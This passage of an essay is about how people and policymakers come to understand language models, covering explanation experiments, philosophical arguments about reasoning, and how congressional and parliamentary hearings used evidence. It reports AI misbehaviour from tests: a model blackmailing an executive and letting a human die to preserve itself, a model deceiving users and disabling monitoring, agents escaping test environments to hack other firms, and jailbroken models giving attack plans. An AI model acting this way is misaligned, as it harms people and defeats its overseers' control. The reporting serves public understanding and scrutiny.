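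People who had watched the machine video showed a larger gap in agreement between Theta's consistent and inconsistent answers. One inconsistent answer, for example, included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the government had banned diving there. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%.

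This caution could not be expected to make people more accurate in this experiment, because half of the inconsistent answers were correct and each question had only two options. Rejecting an inconsistent answer was as likely to hurt as to help. Participants overall were right about 45% of the time, whether the answers they saw were consistent or inconsistent. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, so the same caution could be more useful.

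People who rated language models' cognitive capacities higher also relied more on Theta, with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with it for each extra point in their average rating. Ratings of emotional capacities had no clear relationship with reliance. The video may have had its effect because people who know that software picks words partly at random are quicker to notice an incoherent reply.

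Using Theta seems to have lowered people's cognitive ratings, which the machine video did not do. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated mental capacities after answering the questions gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who rated them first (5.83). The drop was similar among people who had watched the tool video. These comparisons were exploratory, and Theta was unusually bad, but people may learn more about a system's limits from a few poor answers than from an account of how it works.

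The instructions weaken the main finding. The researchers asked people who had seen a video to base their ratings on their experience and "what you just learned in the video", so some viewers of the companion video may have reported what the narrator had told them. Leaving out the five capacities that the video mentioned reduces this problem, but someone who has just heard that models are caring friends can guess what the video implies about the rest.

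The companion video also combined a robot, emotional language and direct claims about empathy, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Each participant saw one message once and answered questions straight afterwards. In the first experiment, 94% had at least a bachelor's degree. The experiments are good evidence that a short message can lead people to attribute more of a mind to language models, at least briefly, but weaker evidence that explaining next-word prediction can never have the opposite effect.

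### Dennett's three stances

Chen and colleagues based their videos on a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain and predict what a complicated system will do. He called them the physical, design and intentional stances. A chess program is the usual example. Its next move follows from the state of its circuits (physical), from the rules its programmers gave it (design), and from its "wanting" to win and "knowing" that its queen is in danger (intentional). All three can be applied to the detective story:

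| Stance | What the prediction uses | Prediction for the story | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The numbers in the model and the operations on them | "Gardener" will get 61% | Nobody could do the calculation by hand, and it covers only this text |
| Design | What developers built and trained the system to do | It will name a plausible culprit | Training can have effects that nobody intended |
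| Intentional | Beliefs and goals | It has noticed the muddy boots, so it will name the gardener | The system may fail where a person who knew as much would not |

People can switch between the stances, because using one doesn't make the others false. Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is a well-known example of a task where the design stance works better than the intentional one. A person who can write an essay can count letters, so a user who thinks of the model as a knowledgeable person will expect it to succeed. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain that the software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", which leaves the model without direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to poor eyesight rather than poor thinking. (Two of the four philosophers who wrote the paper work at Google.)

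Chen and colleagues based their machine video on the physical stance, but "it predicts the next word" contains very little physical detail. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026), one of the four philosophers, classifies the sentence using a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the job a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Next-word prediction is the job, multiplying large tables of numbers is part of the procedure, and the chips are the physical parts. The sentence therefore mostly describes what a model produces, though it sounds like an account of how the model works.

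### The argument and its three meanings

The popular argument that a language model can't think or want anything goes like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Predicting the next word requires neither reasoning nor goals.
3. So a language model neither reasons nor has goals.

The first premise can refer to the model's training, its output or its internal process, and confusing these makes the argument look stronger than it is.

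| What "predicts the next word" refers to | Is it true? | Would it rule out reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| **Training objective:** developers train the model to make the actual next token more probable | Yes for pretraining, but not for all post-training | No, because a training objective does not dictate the method that the model learns |
| **Output format:** the system produces one token at a time | Yes for ordinary chatbots | No, because a mathematician could dictate a proof one word at a time |
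| **Internal process:** the model only looks up which words usually follow these ones | Yes for a table of word counts, but not for a large language model | Probably |

Only the claim about the internal process would support the conclusion, but the usual evidence concerns training or output.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the training objective, "predict the next word", covers an enormous range of tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to produce the conclusion of a logical argument. It might remember a famous example or apply a rule that works for any names. The training objective rewards both, so we can't tell from the objective which one the model learned.

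The output format is just as uninformative. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that models that write out long reasoning use the same word-by-word loop as earlier ones, and that they produce this text because training rewards it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) infers from the shared loop that "reasoning" does not fundamentally distinguish these models from other token-completion models. Both are right about the loop, but concluding from it that the models don't reason requires assuming that no token-completion system could, which is the point in dispute.

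### A subtler version of the argument

Some sceptics accept that a next-word predictor could reason in principle, but argue that next-word prediction already explains everything the model does, so there is no need to mention reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has mockingly used the word "justaism" for the habit of saying that a model is "just a" something.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the simpler one is better. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain someone's arm movement through nerve signals, and a friend can explain it by saying the person wanted a glass of water. Most people accept both. Sceptics about language models need to say why the two kinds of explanation are compatible for people but not for software.

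The simpler explanation isn't always better, either. "It predicted the next word" would explain the answer "gardener", but it would explain "butler" equally well, so it doesn't help anyone predict which answer the model will give. "It keeps track of who was outdoors" is easier to prove wrong. It implies that the answer should change if the muddy boots belong to the butler, and anyone can test this by rewriting the story. If the answer stays the same, that is evidence against the claim.

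### The best case for the sceptics

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues make a better argument than the slogan, based on how models learn. People learn a language by using it with others and working out what those others mean. In the 2021 paper that made "stochastic parrots" famous, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, readers supply the meaning they find in the text.

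In an earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can take the place of one of the people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, explains that the octopus can keep up a plausible social exchange but has no good reply when it would need to connect the words to circumstances it can't observe.

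Today's chatbots have more contact with the world and with listeners than the octopus does, though much less than a child has. Many process photographs as well as text, and post-training uses feedback from people who judged whether a reply answered their question. The octopus argument is also more about meaning than reasoning. A student can reason correctly through an equation without knowing that it describes a falling stone.

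Another sceptical argument is based on models' mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. A system that reasoned about the family should have noticed that she couldn't be the surgeon, so the models had probably matched the question to the familiar riddle.

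Grzankowski and colleagues answer that people make similar mistakes. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many reply "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. One mistake therefore proves little, though a wide enough pattern of failures would be strong evidence that a model can't reason. I would rather see sceptics argue from patterns of failure than from the slogan, because tests could prove claims about those patterns wrong.

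*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models compute. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that turns the current state (here, the text so far) into probabilities for the next one. This is accurate but doesn't specify what the rule computes. A long-division program also turns each state into the next, but it still performs division. The paper makes a stronger point about marketing. Companies chose the label "reasoning model", which brings in associations from human psychology that nobody has shown to apply.

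### What a computer-checked proof adds

The best reply to the sceptics begins with post-training. "Prediction" accurately describes pretraining, because the text contains an actual next token against which the model's probabilities can be checked. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their results, so the probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a human author would continue.

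Such training can produce results that are hard to dismiss as imitation. In late 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of experts an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In a statement that November, the committee called it an "LLM produced result" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

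Lean rejects an argument that merely resembles a proof, however confidently it is written. The model also can't have copied the whole argument from its training data, because nobody had proved the theorem before. The committee did find, however, that the proof rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited.

Lean can only reject bad steps, and there are far too many possible texts of that length for blind guessing to find a valid proof, even with a huge number of attempts. Something in the system must have made good steps much more likely than chance. A system that writes one token at a time can therefore reason, if reasoning means getting from premises to conclusions that follow from them, in cases nobody has solved before. The proof doesn't settle the matter if reasoning also requires conscious understanding.

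The committee's work also offers some support for Bender's side. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. People had to check what the symbols were about because Lean checks only how they follow from one another. Human mathematicians misstate theorems too, so this doesn't show that the model lacked understanding, but a valid proof is better evidence of reasoning than of a grasp of meaning.

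An even more famous proof, of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, appeared the same month. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it "working with Claude", and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement of "full confidence" in it. Because this was joint work, it is harder to tell how much of the reasoning was the model's.

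### Reasoning without goals or feelings

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a brilliant proof that the system must want or feel something. A chess program can find a winning move that no human would see, but few people think it is disappointed when it loses.

In a weak sense, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards the same result when circumstances change, which researchers can test by putting obstacles in its way. Knowing what training rewarded is not enough to identify the goal, because a model rewarded for correct answers may have learned to produce whatever its grader accepts. The weak sense can be enough for practical purposes, since a chess program can beat its opponent without wanting anything.

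Shevlin compares three views of what explains such behaviour. The first is that language models are mindless machines, and that talk of their beliefs is false and inappropriate. The second is that they are role-players, so users can talk about a chatbot's beliefs as they would about those of a character in a novel, without taking them literally. This is a sensible way to treat a chatbot that claims to have a body. But an actor who plays an angry king has real intentions that explain the performance, and Shevlin asks what would explain a chatbot's. Imitation of human writing might be enough to explain a model that has only been pretrained, whose tone and personality shift. It is a less satisfying explanation for an assistant that keeps a stable character, takes in new information and carries out tasks.

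Shevlin therefore takes seriously a third view, that language models are minimal cognitive agents with something like beliefs and desires. Dennett's approach makes this easy to accept, because for him a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer picks out real patterns in its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs are internal representations with a particular structure, so a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A chess program's "beliefs" cover only the game, while a language model's cover almost anything people write about. But the beliefs a language model picks up in conversation often disappear when the conversation ends.

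This proposal depends on Shevlin setting aside consciousness and the question of whether a model's internal states are really about anything. Many sceptics, including Bender, would start with that question.

### Where the explanation does count

How a model was trained matters much more when the subject is feelings. Human writing is full of people describing their pain, joy and boredom. We would expect a model trained to continue such writing to produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, who defend a modest version of the view that language models have minds, accept that this plausibly undercuts a model's reports of experience.

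In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's LaMDA model was conscious, and published transcripts in which it claimed to feel "happy or sad at times". Shevlin adds that models also make obviously false claims about themselves, which is a reason to distrust claims like LaMDA's. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie".

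Learning that a language model predicts the next word removes its statements about feelings as evidence that it has them, but doesn't provide evidence that it lacks them. Similarly, if a witness turns out to be reading from a script, the testimony is no longer evidence, but the events it describes might still have happened.

Some mental concepts also depend more on mechanism than others. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet many do well at tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say that they solve these tasks without mental images, not that they have an unusual kind of image. Shevlin calls concepts like mental imagery "deep" because they require a particular process, and puts pain and nausea in the same group. Belief and desire are "shallow" because people attribute them mainly on the basis of behaviour. An explanation of how a language model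 works can therefore be a good reason to doubt that it feels sick, but a poor one to doubt that it believes Paris is in France.

### Better captions

Learning that a chatbot predicts words gives a viewer good reason to stop believing that it copies answers from a database, to expect a different reply on a second try, and to doubt its reports of sadness, but not to conclude that it can't reason. So the people whose cognitive ratings did not change after they watched Chen and colleagues' machine video did not necessarily misunderstand it. The people who gave higher emotional ratings after the companion video had little evidence for them beyond what the narrator said.

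A more careful caption for the USC and Columbia charts might read, "This chart shows the probabilities the model calculated for the next word. It does not show how the model calculated them." Researchers could show people the same chart with this caption, USC's or Columbia's, assigned at random. They would need to ask about reasoning, goals and feelings separately, since an average of 40 capacities can hide a change in any one. They could also ask people to predict what the model will do when the muddy boots belong to the butler.

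## How explanations of language models reach policymakers

Legislators learn about language models from official explainers, private briefings, live demonstrations, hearings and the reports that AI companies publish about their own products. They probably spend little time looking at charts of next-word probabilities. Many of the people who explain language models to legislators also want them to do something, such as fund an agency or restrict an export, and this affects which examples the explainers choose.

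### Three official explainers

Policymakers who want a neutral account can turn to texts from public bodies. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is already dated, since the deadline for evidence to its inquiry was September 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. The Congressional Research Service, which serves members of the US Congress, covers the subject in two pages in the April 2025 version of *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The longest and most recent of the three is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries.

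| | House of Lords | Congressional Research Service | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems do | "predict sequences" | "match the style and appearance of the underlying training data" | "learn patterns from large amounts of data" |
| Figures in the explanation | Products sorted by task, the supply chain, degrees of openness, who owns which stage | None | A network of connected "neurons", the stages of development, an agent with its tools |
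| Post-training | A sentence on fine-tuning | Nothing | Human feedback, and rewards for answers that a computer can check |
| Agents | Speculation about an autonomous personal assistant | Nothing | A definition, a diagram and examples |

The Lords committee used prediction to explain hallucination, writing that language models are "structurally designed around probability and plausibility" rather than factual accuracy. This is a fair account of why a fluent answer can be false. None of the committee's four figures shows a model producing text. The most detailed, borrowed from the British competition regulator, traces the supply chain from computing power, staff and data, through the companies that build models, to the apps people use. A box in that figure describes fine-tuning as extra training "for particular use cases or behaviour". In the main text, the committee mentions only better performance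 and specialised tasks, so a peer who skipped the figure could easily think of a chatbot as a text predictor and of fine-tuning as an optional improvement.

The American explainer doesn't mention prediction. Its phrase about style and appearance would lead readers to expect good imitation, but not a model that refuses a request or solves a new problem. Laurie Harris, the analyst who wrote it, warns that users can trick a system into ignoring its "built-in safety rules". But she doesn't explain post-training, so readers can't tell that developers train many of these "rules" into the model's weights.

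Harris also took the description of reasoning models from OpenAI's announcement of its own product. OpenAI wrote that these models "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Harris quoted this, introduced it with "in an attempt to", and added that the models still often make mistakes. But the text has no other description of reasoning models, so a member of Congress who reads it gets a company's account of what reasoning text is.

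The international report gives by far the fullest explanation, and its section on how the systems work doesn't mention next-word prediction. It separates the model (GPT-5) from the product (ChatGPT), which is useful because most of the false expectations in the programmers' chat logs concerned the product. But it simplifies post-training. It says developers alternate between training and testing "until results show that the model meets desired specifications", and doesn't mention that the same training can reward flattery. The section describes agents as systems designed to pursue goals that users often specify. A later chapter covers the possibility that a system will escape human control.

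The report also prints reasoning text, in an example where two models attempt a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The first answers "sugar cube" and explains that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The second considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then correctly chooses the coffee bean. The example shows that working through a problem can help, but it is a single riddle with edited replies. The section describes such text as the "intermediate explanations" that systems go through. It warns that the text can be irrelevant or repetitive, but doesn't mention that it can leave out what caused the answer. When researchers gave models hints that influenced their answers, the reasoning text usually omitted the hints.

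### Briefings behind closed doors

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave staff of a House committee classified briefings on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such meetings with congressional committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the House Homeland Security Committee also met privately with company representatives before a public hearing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself.

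Secrecy makes sense when the subject is how to break into a power grid, but it also keeps outsiders from checking which examples the companies chose, whether they mentioned failures, or what the aides concluded.

Stories told to policymakers in private meetings occasionally become public. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Krishnamoorthi said that if someone entered a year of diary entries into Claude, it could accurately predict what they had left out. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that this claim came from an earlier meeting, where Clark had told committee members about giving Claude some diary entries written after the birth of a child. In public, Clark answered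 more cautiously, "Sometimes that is accurate." Nobody asked how often it was accurate, or whether the same guesses would have seemed accurate to any new parent.

Campaigners brief legislators too. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, sent MPs a briefing before a British parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from the group for helping with his speech and urged colleagues to read the briefing, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), an unofficial website.

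### Demonstrations for legislators

CivAI is an American non-profit that shows officials live software instead of research papers. Its *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* promises "a tangible understanding" of how easy AI will make cybercrime. The security demonstration has four parts, including personalised phishing messages, fake images and a cloned voice, and the viewer can be the target. "It hits qualitatively differently when you see it for yourself," co-founder Lucas Hansen says in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*. The demonstrations aren't open to the public, but approved organisations can ask to see them.

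CivAI's audiences have included a working group of state lawmakers from across the United States, staff of the federal standards agency NIST and police officials from the Washington area, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Hansen and a colleague also testified to a committee of the Texas House. More recently, CivAI has worked with lawmakers on AI surveillance, the subject of a Politico feature in September 2026. The organisation doesn't seem to have published any measurement of what officials believed before and after a demonstration, or of what they did next. Hansen may well be right that hearing a clone of your own voice is more memorable than reading about one, but people who vividly remember a demonstration can still misjudge how common or successful such attacks are.

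These displays show what a system can do but explain little about how it does it. A demonstration for House members in April 2026 came closer to an explanation. Researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security let members question models that had lost their safety training. In *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, Nickel (2026) describes how the researchers distinguished "censored" models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from "abliterated" ones, in which someone has deactivated the refusal mechanism. The researchers had asked one of each to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

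Presenting both replies to the same request is better evidence than presenting only the alarming one. It also shows that a model's refusals come from something developers added and others can remove, a point missing from both the Lords report and the American explainer.

The members couldn't judge whether the instructions would work. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters that it answered in "under three seconds". Another member was struck that such models answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. But a quick, fluent answer can be wrong. Experts would have to check the plans and compare them with what a search engine finds to assess the added danger. The models' names were also hidden, so members couldn't connect what they saw to a particular product.

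Research on explanations has reached Congress directly at least once. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, brought research teams to a House office building. Its press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), called the event a "hands-on tech exhibition". In *U.S. Capitol — AI Congressional Demo Speaker*, Fonseca mentions presenting work on AI safety and explainability there with Andrew Bell. Neither page describes what the visitors thought of it.

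### One experiment, told four ways

The committee that heard about the diary also heard about the blackmail experiment later featured on *60 Minutes*, which used a fictional company's emails. In his written *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said that "in some scenarios" Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair "in an attempt to preserve itself", and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He added that the situation was extreme and that his company had not seen such behaviour in the real world.

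Clark was careful about how often the threat occurred but less careful about why. Self-preservation is an interpretation of the observable threat, and the testimony gave no evidence to distinguish it from other explanations, such as the model continuing the kind of story that the emails set up.

Neal Dunn, a Republican member, had read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter. Dunn stressed twice that it was an experiment, but wasn't sure which model was tested ("I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude"). Dunn said Claude had used "damning information he believed to be true" without trying to verify it, a retelling that gave the model beliefs and a careless attitude to evidence. Dunn then turned from the fictional office to personal computers, and asked whether to worry that one might "turn on me" and use banking data. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it. After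 more discussion, about models that behave well until a trigger phrase appears, Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Krishnamoorthi asked about a second experiment, in which a model named Alex could let a man named Kyle die. He said Alex "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human, correct?" Clark answered that in extreme test scenarios models "sometimes" take actions that the company needs to study. Krishnamoorthi summarized this as "So the answer is yes," leaving out both "sometimes" and the test conditions, and Clark agreed.

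This is typical of hearings, where members have five minutes each and a short answer is easier to use afterwards. Both men understood the main finding, that a model took a harmful action nobody had asked for, but they lost the information needed to judge how likely such an action is outside a test.

Clark used the blackmail experiment to argue for federal testing of AI models and for tighter control of chip exports to China. The experiment supports the case for testing well, since only a test revealed the behaviour. Clark also wrote that America can manage such risks at home but "can't manage it in China", but the experiment is weak support for export controls because the model it tested was American.

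### Posters of chatbot replies

Krishnamoorthi also brought posters. One showed a therapy chatbot replying "That sounds perfect, Bobby" to a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents. Two others showed how different models responded when the congressman's staff asked for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude refused, and the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote one. The committee also watched a clip from *The Matrix*, shown to illustrate AI that has escaped human control.

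A poster of one reply doesn't show how often the model replies that way. Clark's written testimony contained a better comparison, on another dangerous subject. Anthropic had asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4 of them, and two versions of Claude refused 13 and 12. The difference was large, but Claude still answered about half the questions, which a poster of Claude refusing would not show. Anthropic was also testing its own product against a competitor's, which is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

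During the hearing, Krishnamoorthi tested Claude by asking it to describe the committee's chairman. The answer included "appropriations expertise, Michigan advocacy, and bipartisan leadership". He concluded, perhaps jokingly, "I think it is accurate. I think we just tested it", but a flattering description of a politician is a very undemanding test.

### "Pattern recognition" in Westminster

In December 2025, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley came closer than anyone else in these debates to giving the next-word account. He said that AI is "very good at pattern recognition" and that ChatGPT is essentially "the same technology that I was taught at university many years ago", with more computing power and data. "Today's technology takes a question and gives us an answer," he told MPs, and he concluded that Parliament should regulate how people use it. He compared regulating the technology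 itself to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

This account of neural networks is partly right, but it leaves out post-training, and the sentence about questions and answers leaves out agents. Earlier in the same debate, Mohamed had described a cyberattack on about 30 targets in which, according to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A person who pictures software that answers questions would not easily understand how it could do that.

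Wrigley also explained why chatbots give different answers to the same question: "Because it is recognising patterns, we cannot predict what it will do." The variation comes largely from the random draw among likely tokens. But he was right that testers who compare a program's output with one expected result will need other methods for a system whose wording changes each time.

MPs on the other side relied on reports of deception. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru said that Apollo Research had found an OpenAI model "trying to deceive users to accomplish its goals" and disabling monitoring. His description fits the scheming study in which researchers had told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", an instruction that Lake didn't mention. Mohamed presented CICERO, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*, as a system that had taught itself to deceive, citing the alliances it made and then broke.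 The example shows that training can produce misleading statements, but breaking alliances is an ordinary way to win at *Diplomacy*.

Wrigley described a mechanism but said little about what current systems do. Lake and Mohamed described behaviour, with little about the conditions that produced it. Nobody in the debate combined the two kinds of description, which would have been difficult in the three minutes most speakers had.

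### What companies report about themselves

Much of this material originally came from the companies. Besides the cyberattack, Mohamed quoted OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week, which he calculated to be 560,000 people. Only OpenAI could have supplied that percentage, because only it can see the conversations.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems during security tests. The following month 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents and whether the agents had evaded its controls, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Their questions drew on Reuters' reporting and OpenAI's disclosure. A letter to the Speaker of the House, published by the Office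 of Rep. Casar (2026), demanded open hearings with the companies' chief executives.

These disclosures differ from an excerpt of reasoning text because they describe actions that affected other organisations, and the victims can confirm them. Words such as "rogue" and "escape" can suggest that a model wants freedom, but the case for a hearing doesn't depend on that, because a model that leaves its test environment to pursue its assigned task has still defeated the containment.

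A company's reports about its own models may also serve its interests. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes House members voicing concern in April 2026 about Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was so capable that only selected customers could use it. Such an announcement is both a warning and an advertisement. A company's admission that its agents hacked somebody is harder to read as advertising, so it deserves more weight. In both cases, legislators depend on what the company decides to release. Policymakers know little about how developers build and test the most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies, which the international report lists as a gap in the evidence.

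### What do policymakers themselves believe?

No published survey or experiment seems to have tested what legislators or their aides think happens when a chatbot answers a question. The best-known study of policymakers' ideas about AI, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), is older than ChatGPT and concerns definitions. It surveyed AI researchers, who preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, and reviewed policy documents, which tended to compare systems with human thinking or behaviour. Later documents still make this comparison. The American explainer defines AI by tasks "commonly considered to require human intelligence", and the Lords report refers to "human brainpower". POST's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an explainer from the UK Parliament's science office, notes that there is no universally agreed definition. However,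 a definition in a document is weak evidence of what any one policymaker believes.

Remarks in debates are more personal. Jim Shannon, a Northern Irish MP, told the House of Commons that AI was something "I know very little about", and Dunn said much the same in Washington. Such remarks are hardly a fair sample, though, because members who are confused but don't admit it can't be identified from the transcript.

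Some policymakers have learned about language models by using them. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, let a local company build "AI Mark", a chatbot with his voice and opinions. With loose restrictions, it wrote dating profiles and inaccurate haikus about another MP, and people could get it to say things that weren't true. With tight restrictions, it responded only to key phrases. Sewards read thousands of transcripts, decided that usefulness and safety conflict, and shut it down. The Congressional Research Service spent two years testing six models on summarizing bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, its director told a House committee in June 2026, according to FedScoop. The director was also asking for $1.6 million a year, partly to pay for better models.

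Such experience may teach people more than an explainer does. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, using the unreliable Theta seems to have lowered people's opinion of language models, while the machine video did not. But the participants were recruited online, as were nearly all the people whose reactions to explanations researchers have measured. Claims that legislators think chatbots look up answers in a database, or that the phrase "preserve itself" makes a committee think a model has a mind, rely on evidence from the public rather than from policymakers.

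Using participants in an online study as stand-ins for legislators could mislead in either direction. Legislators have aides, can question the people who build the models, and hear from rival campaigners, whereas each of Chen and colleagues' participants watched at most one video. But a legislator who already supports or opposes a bill has a reason to prefer one account of a language model to another, which a study participant does not.

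## What these beliefs do in disputes over rules for AI

A rule for AI can depend on an unstated belief about how models work. A right to an explanation is useful only if someone can give one, and an inspector learns little from a model's published instructions unless the model follows them. Similar assumptions affect arguments about catastrophic risk and who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

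### The right to an explanation in EU law

Suppose a language model writes an assessment of a loan application for a loan officer, and the bank refuses the loan. People who campaign for a right to an explanation believe that the bank could find the reasons and tell the applicant. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must also be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

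The EU's AI Act deals with explanations in two places. The first, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight, but they have to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable".

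The second gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The organisation that made the decision has to provide them. The right covers listed uses such as credit, employment and education, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, notes that it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so data protection law often comes first.

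Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act start to apply at different times. In July 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, and *Article 113* now gives later dates for the chapter that contains Article 13. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

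| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13, for listed uses such as credit and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The right may still be of little use before December 2027. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the chapter's start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts every system a bank could be using today, though a court might read the two articles together differently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

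### Would a saliency map or reasoning text be enough?

Neither article specifies a method of explanation. A saliency map of the loan application could provide part of the information that Article 13 requires, but not all of it, because the loan officer also needs to know how accurate the system is and when it fails. The map would also have to help the officer interpret the output, but people in the credit card study drew conclusions that such displays could not support.

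The map would be even less useful to the applicant, who needs to know what would have changed the decision. A high score for "two years unemployed" doesn't show that. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a data protection case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a complex formula was not an adequate explanation, and suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result.

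Reasoning text looks much more like an answer to the applicant's question. Suppose it says that a gap in employment makes the applicant a poor risk, when in fact the applicant's postcode had lowered the model's assessment. The text is then a false account of the model, but if the loan officer read it and refused the loan because of the gap, the gap was still a main element of the officer's decision. The bank could quote the text accurately without mentioning the postcode, which the applicant would need to know about to allege discrimination.

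Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, which no display of the model can provide. The bank has to describe that role itself, including who read the assessment and whether they could overrule it.

### Fluent reasons in police work

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) reject the belief that a language model can supply the reasons for its own output, arguing that its justifications give only "the appearance of explanation". The paper is about British policing, where forces have experience with older tools built for a single task, such as estimating whether someone will reoffend. Analysts can vary the inputs to such a tool and see which ones change the score. A force that uses a company's language model over the internet can't examine the model's internals. It receives a fluent justification instead, and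 an officer reading it can't tell whether it reflects the basis for the assessment.

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output, but Relins and Birks consider this incoherent for much of this work. To find an error in an analysis, the reviewer has to know the correct analysis or work it out, and they argue that the model has then saved no work.

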